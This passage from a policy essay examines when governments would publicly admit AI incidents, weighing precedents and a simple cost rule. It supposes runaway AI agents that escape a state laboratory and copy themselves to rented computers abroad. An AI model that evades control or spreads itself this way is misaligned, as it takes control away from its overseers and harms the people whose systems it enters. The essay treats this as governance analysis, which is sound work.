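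Governments and companies also face different consequences for admitting an incident. A company may face fines and lawsuits, while a state may face sanctions or retaliation and would give the victim's government evidence for a legal claim. In 2026, companies had some protection because they were not alone in having incidents to admit. Anthropic found its three break-ins after OpenAI had already admitted one. The first government to admit losing control of its agents would not have that protection.

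One reason states may be more likely than companies to admit an incident is that a new government can blame the old one with little harm to itself. Yeltsin made his remark about Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union had dissolved. A company's new chief executive can also blame a predecessor, but the company still has to pay the damages.

Two episodes from 2026 came close to being state incidents, but neither shows a government concealing or admitting a loss of control. Anthropic, not the UK AI Security Institute, disclosed what Mythos 5 did in the institute's test, but that does not by itself mean the institute tried to hide it. It remains unclear whether AI contributed to the error in the Minab school strike.

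The Dutch government came closer to an admission over a much older system. From 2013 to 2019 its tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for checking. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. In 2017 one of its lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly in a group of these cases, but parliament did not see her memo until 2020. The parents, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

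This precedent is imperfect because harsh rules and officials' own decisions did much of the damage, and the government mainly admitted to these. The victims were also citizens who could describe on television what had happened to them. The invented laboratory's only known victim is a foreign company, so the laboratory's government would have no comparable group of voters to answer to.

### Mass harm or the need for help

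Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to act only after a disaster. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that rapid progress on international rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They draw on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They discuss new rules, not admissions, but similar reasoning suggests that a government would admit an AI incident only if the incident had caused mass harm, because nobody would force it to answer questions about a small one.

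The record partly supports this view. No government admitted releasing the harmless ruthenium cloud, whereas the Soviet Union and Iran each admitted within days that they had shot down an airliner, killing 269 and 176 people respectively. But the Soviet state blamed the deaths at Sverdlovsk on meat for more than a decade, so deaths alone do not force an admission if the government controls the evidence.

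The rule suggests this is because mass harm makes the consequences worse both for being caught in a lie and for admitting responsibility. If A and L both double, to 20 and 24, and the government needs no help, p must still exceed 83% before admission is the better choice. Harm makes admission more likely only if it raises L faster than A, or if it makes the evidence much harder to doubt.

On the other hand, a government might speak long before a disaster because it needs foreign help, though two Russian submarine accidents show that this need doesn't guarantee a quick admission. When the *Kursk* sank in August 2000, the navy played down the accident and took four days to accept offers of foreign help. All 118 men on board died. In August 2005, a small Russian submarine became trapped off the Pacific coast, and the navy asked other countries for help within about a day. A British team cut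 it free with a remote-controlled vehicle, and all seven men survived. The need for help was similar in both cases, but the public disaster of 2000 may have taught the navy how much harm delay could do.

Runaway agents could create a similar need. If they had copied themselves to rented computers in several countries, the laboratory would need cloud companies and foreign governments to switch those machines off. Those companies and governments would want to know what they were looking for. This makes H large. With p at 0.4, an H of 6 brings the total to 10.8, just enough to outweigh an A of 10, so a government might admit an incident that it could probably have hidden.

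OpenAI's request to Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials modestly supports this argument, because it led the two companies to establish who was responsible. A state laboratory would be more likely to need a victim's help than to face any of the other pressures on OpenAI that summer.

The main objection is that a government can ask for help in private. It could call the few cloud companies involved, or tell their governments and ask them to keep the incident secret. Carson's work suggests that they might agree. Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours of a harm crossing borders. This would make private admissions quicker and more useful, but the public might still hear nothing.

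Private calls would work less well if the agents had reached thousands of computers with unknown owners, and the government would then have to publish something. But its cyber security agency could issue a warning that listed the addresses to block and the files to delete without saying where the agents came from. The need for help would probably lead to a private admission before a public one. An investigator who suspects an incident should look for an official warning from that week that gives unusually exact technical details but doesn't explain how the agency got them.
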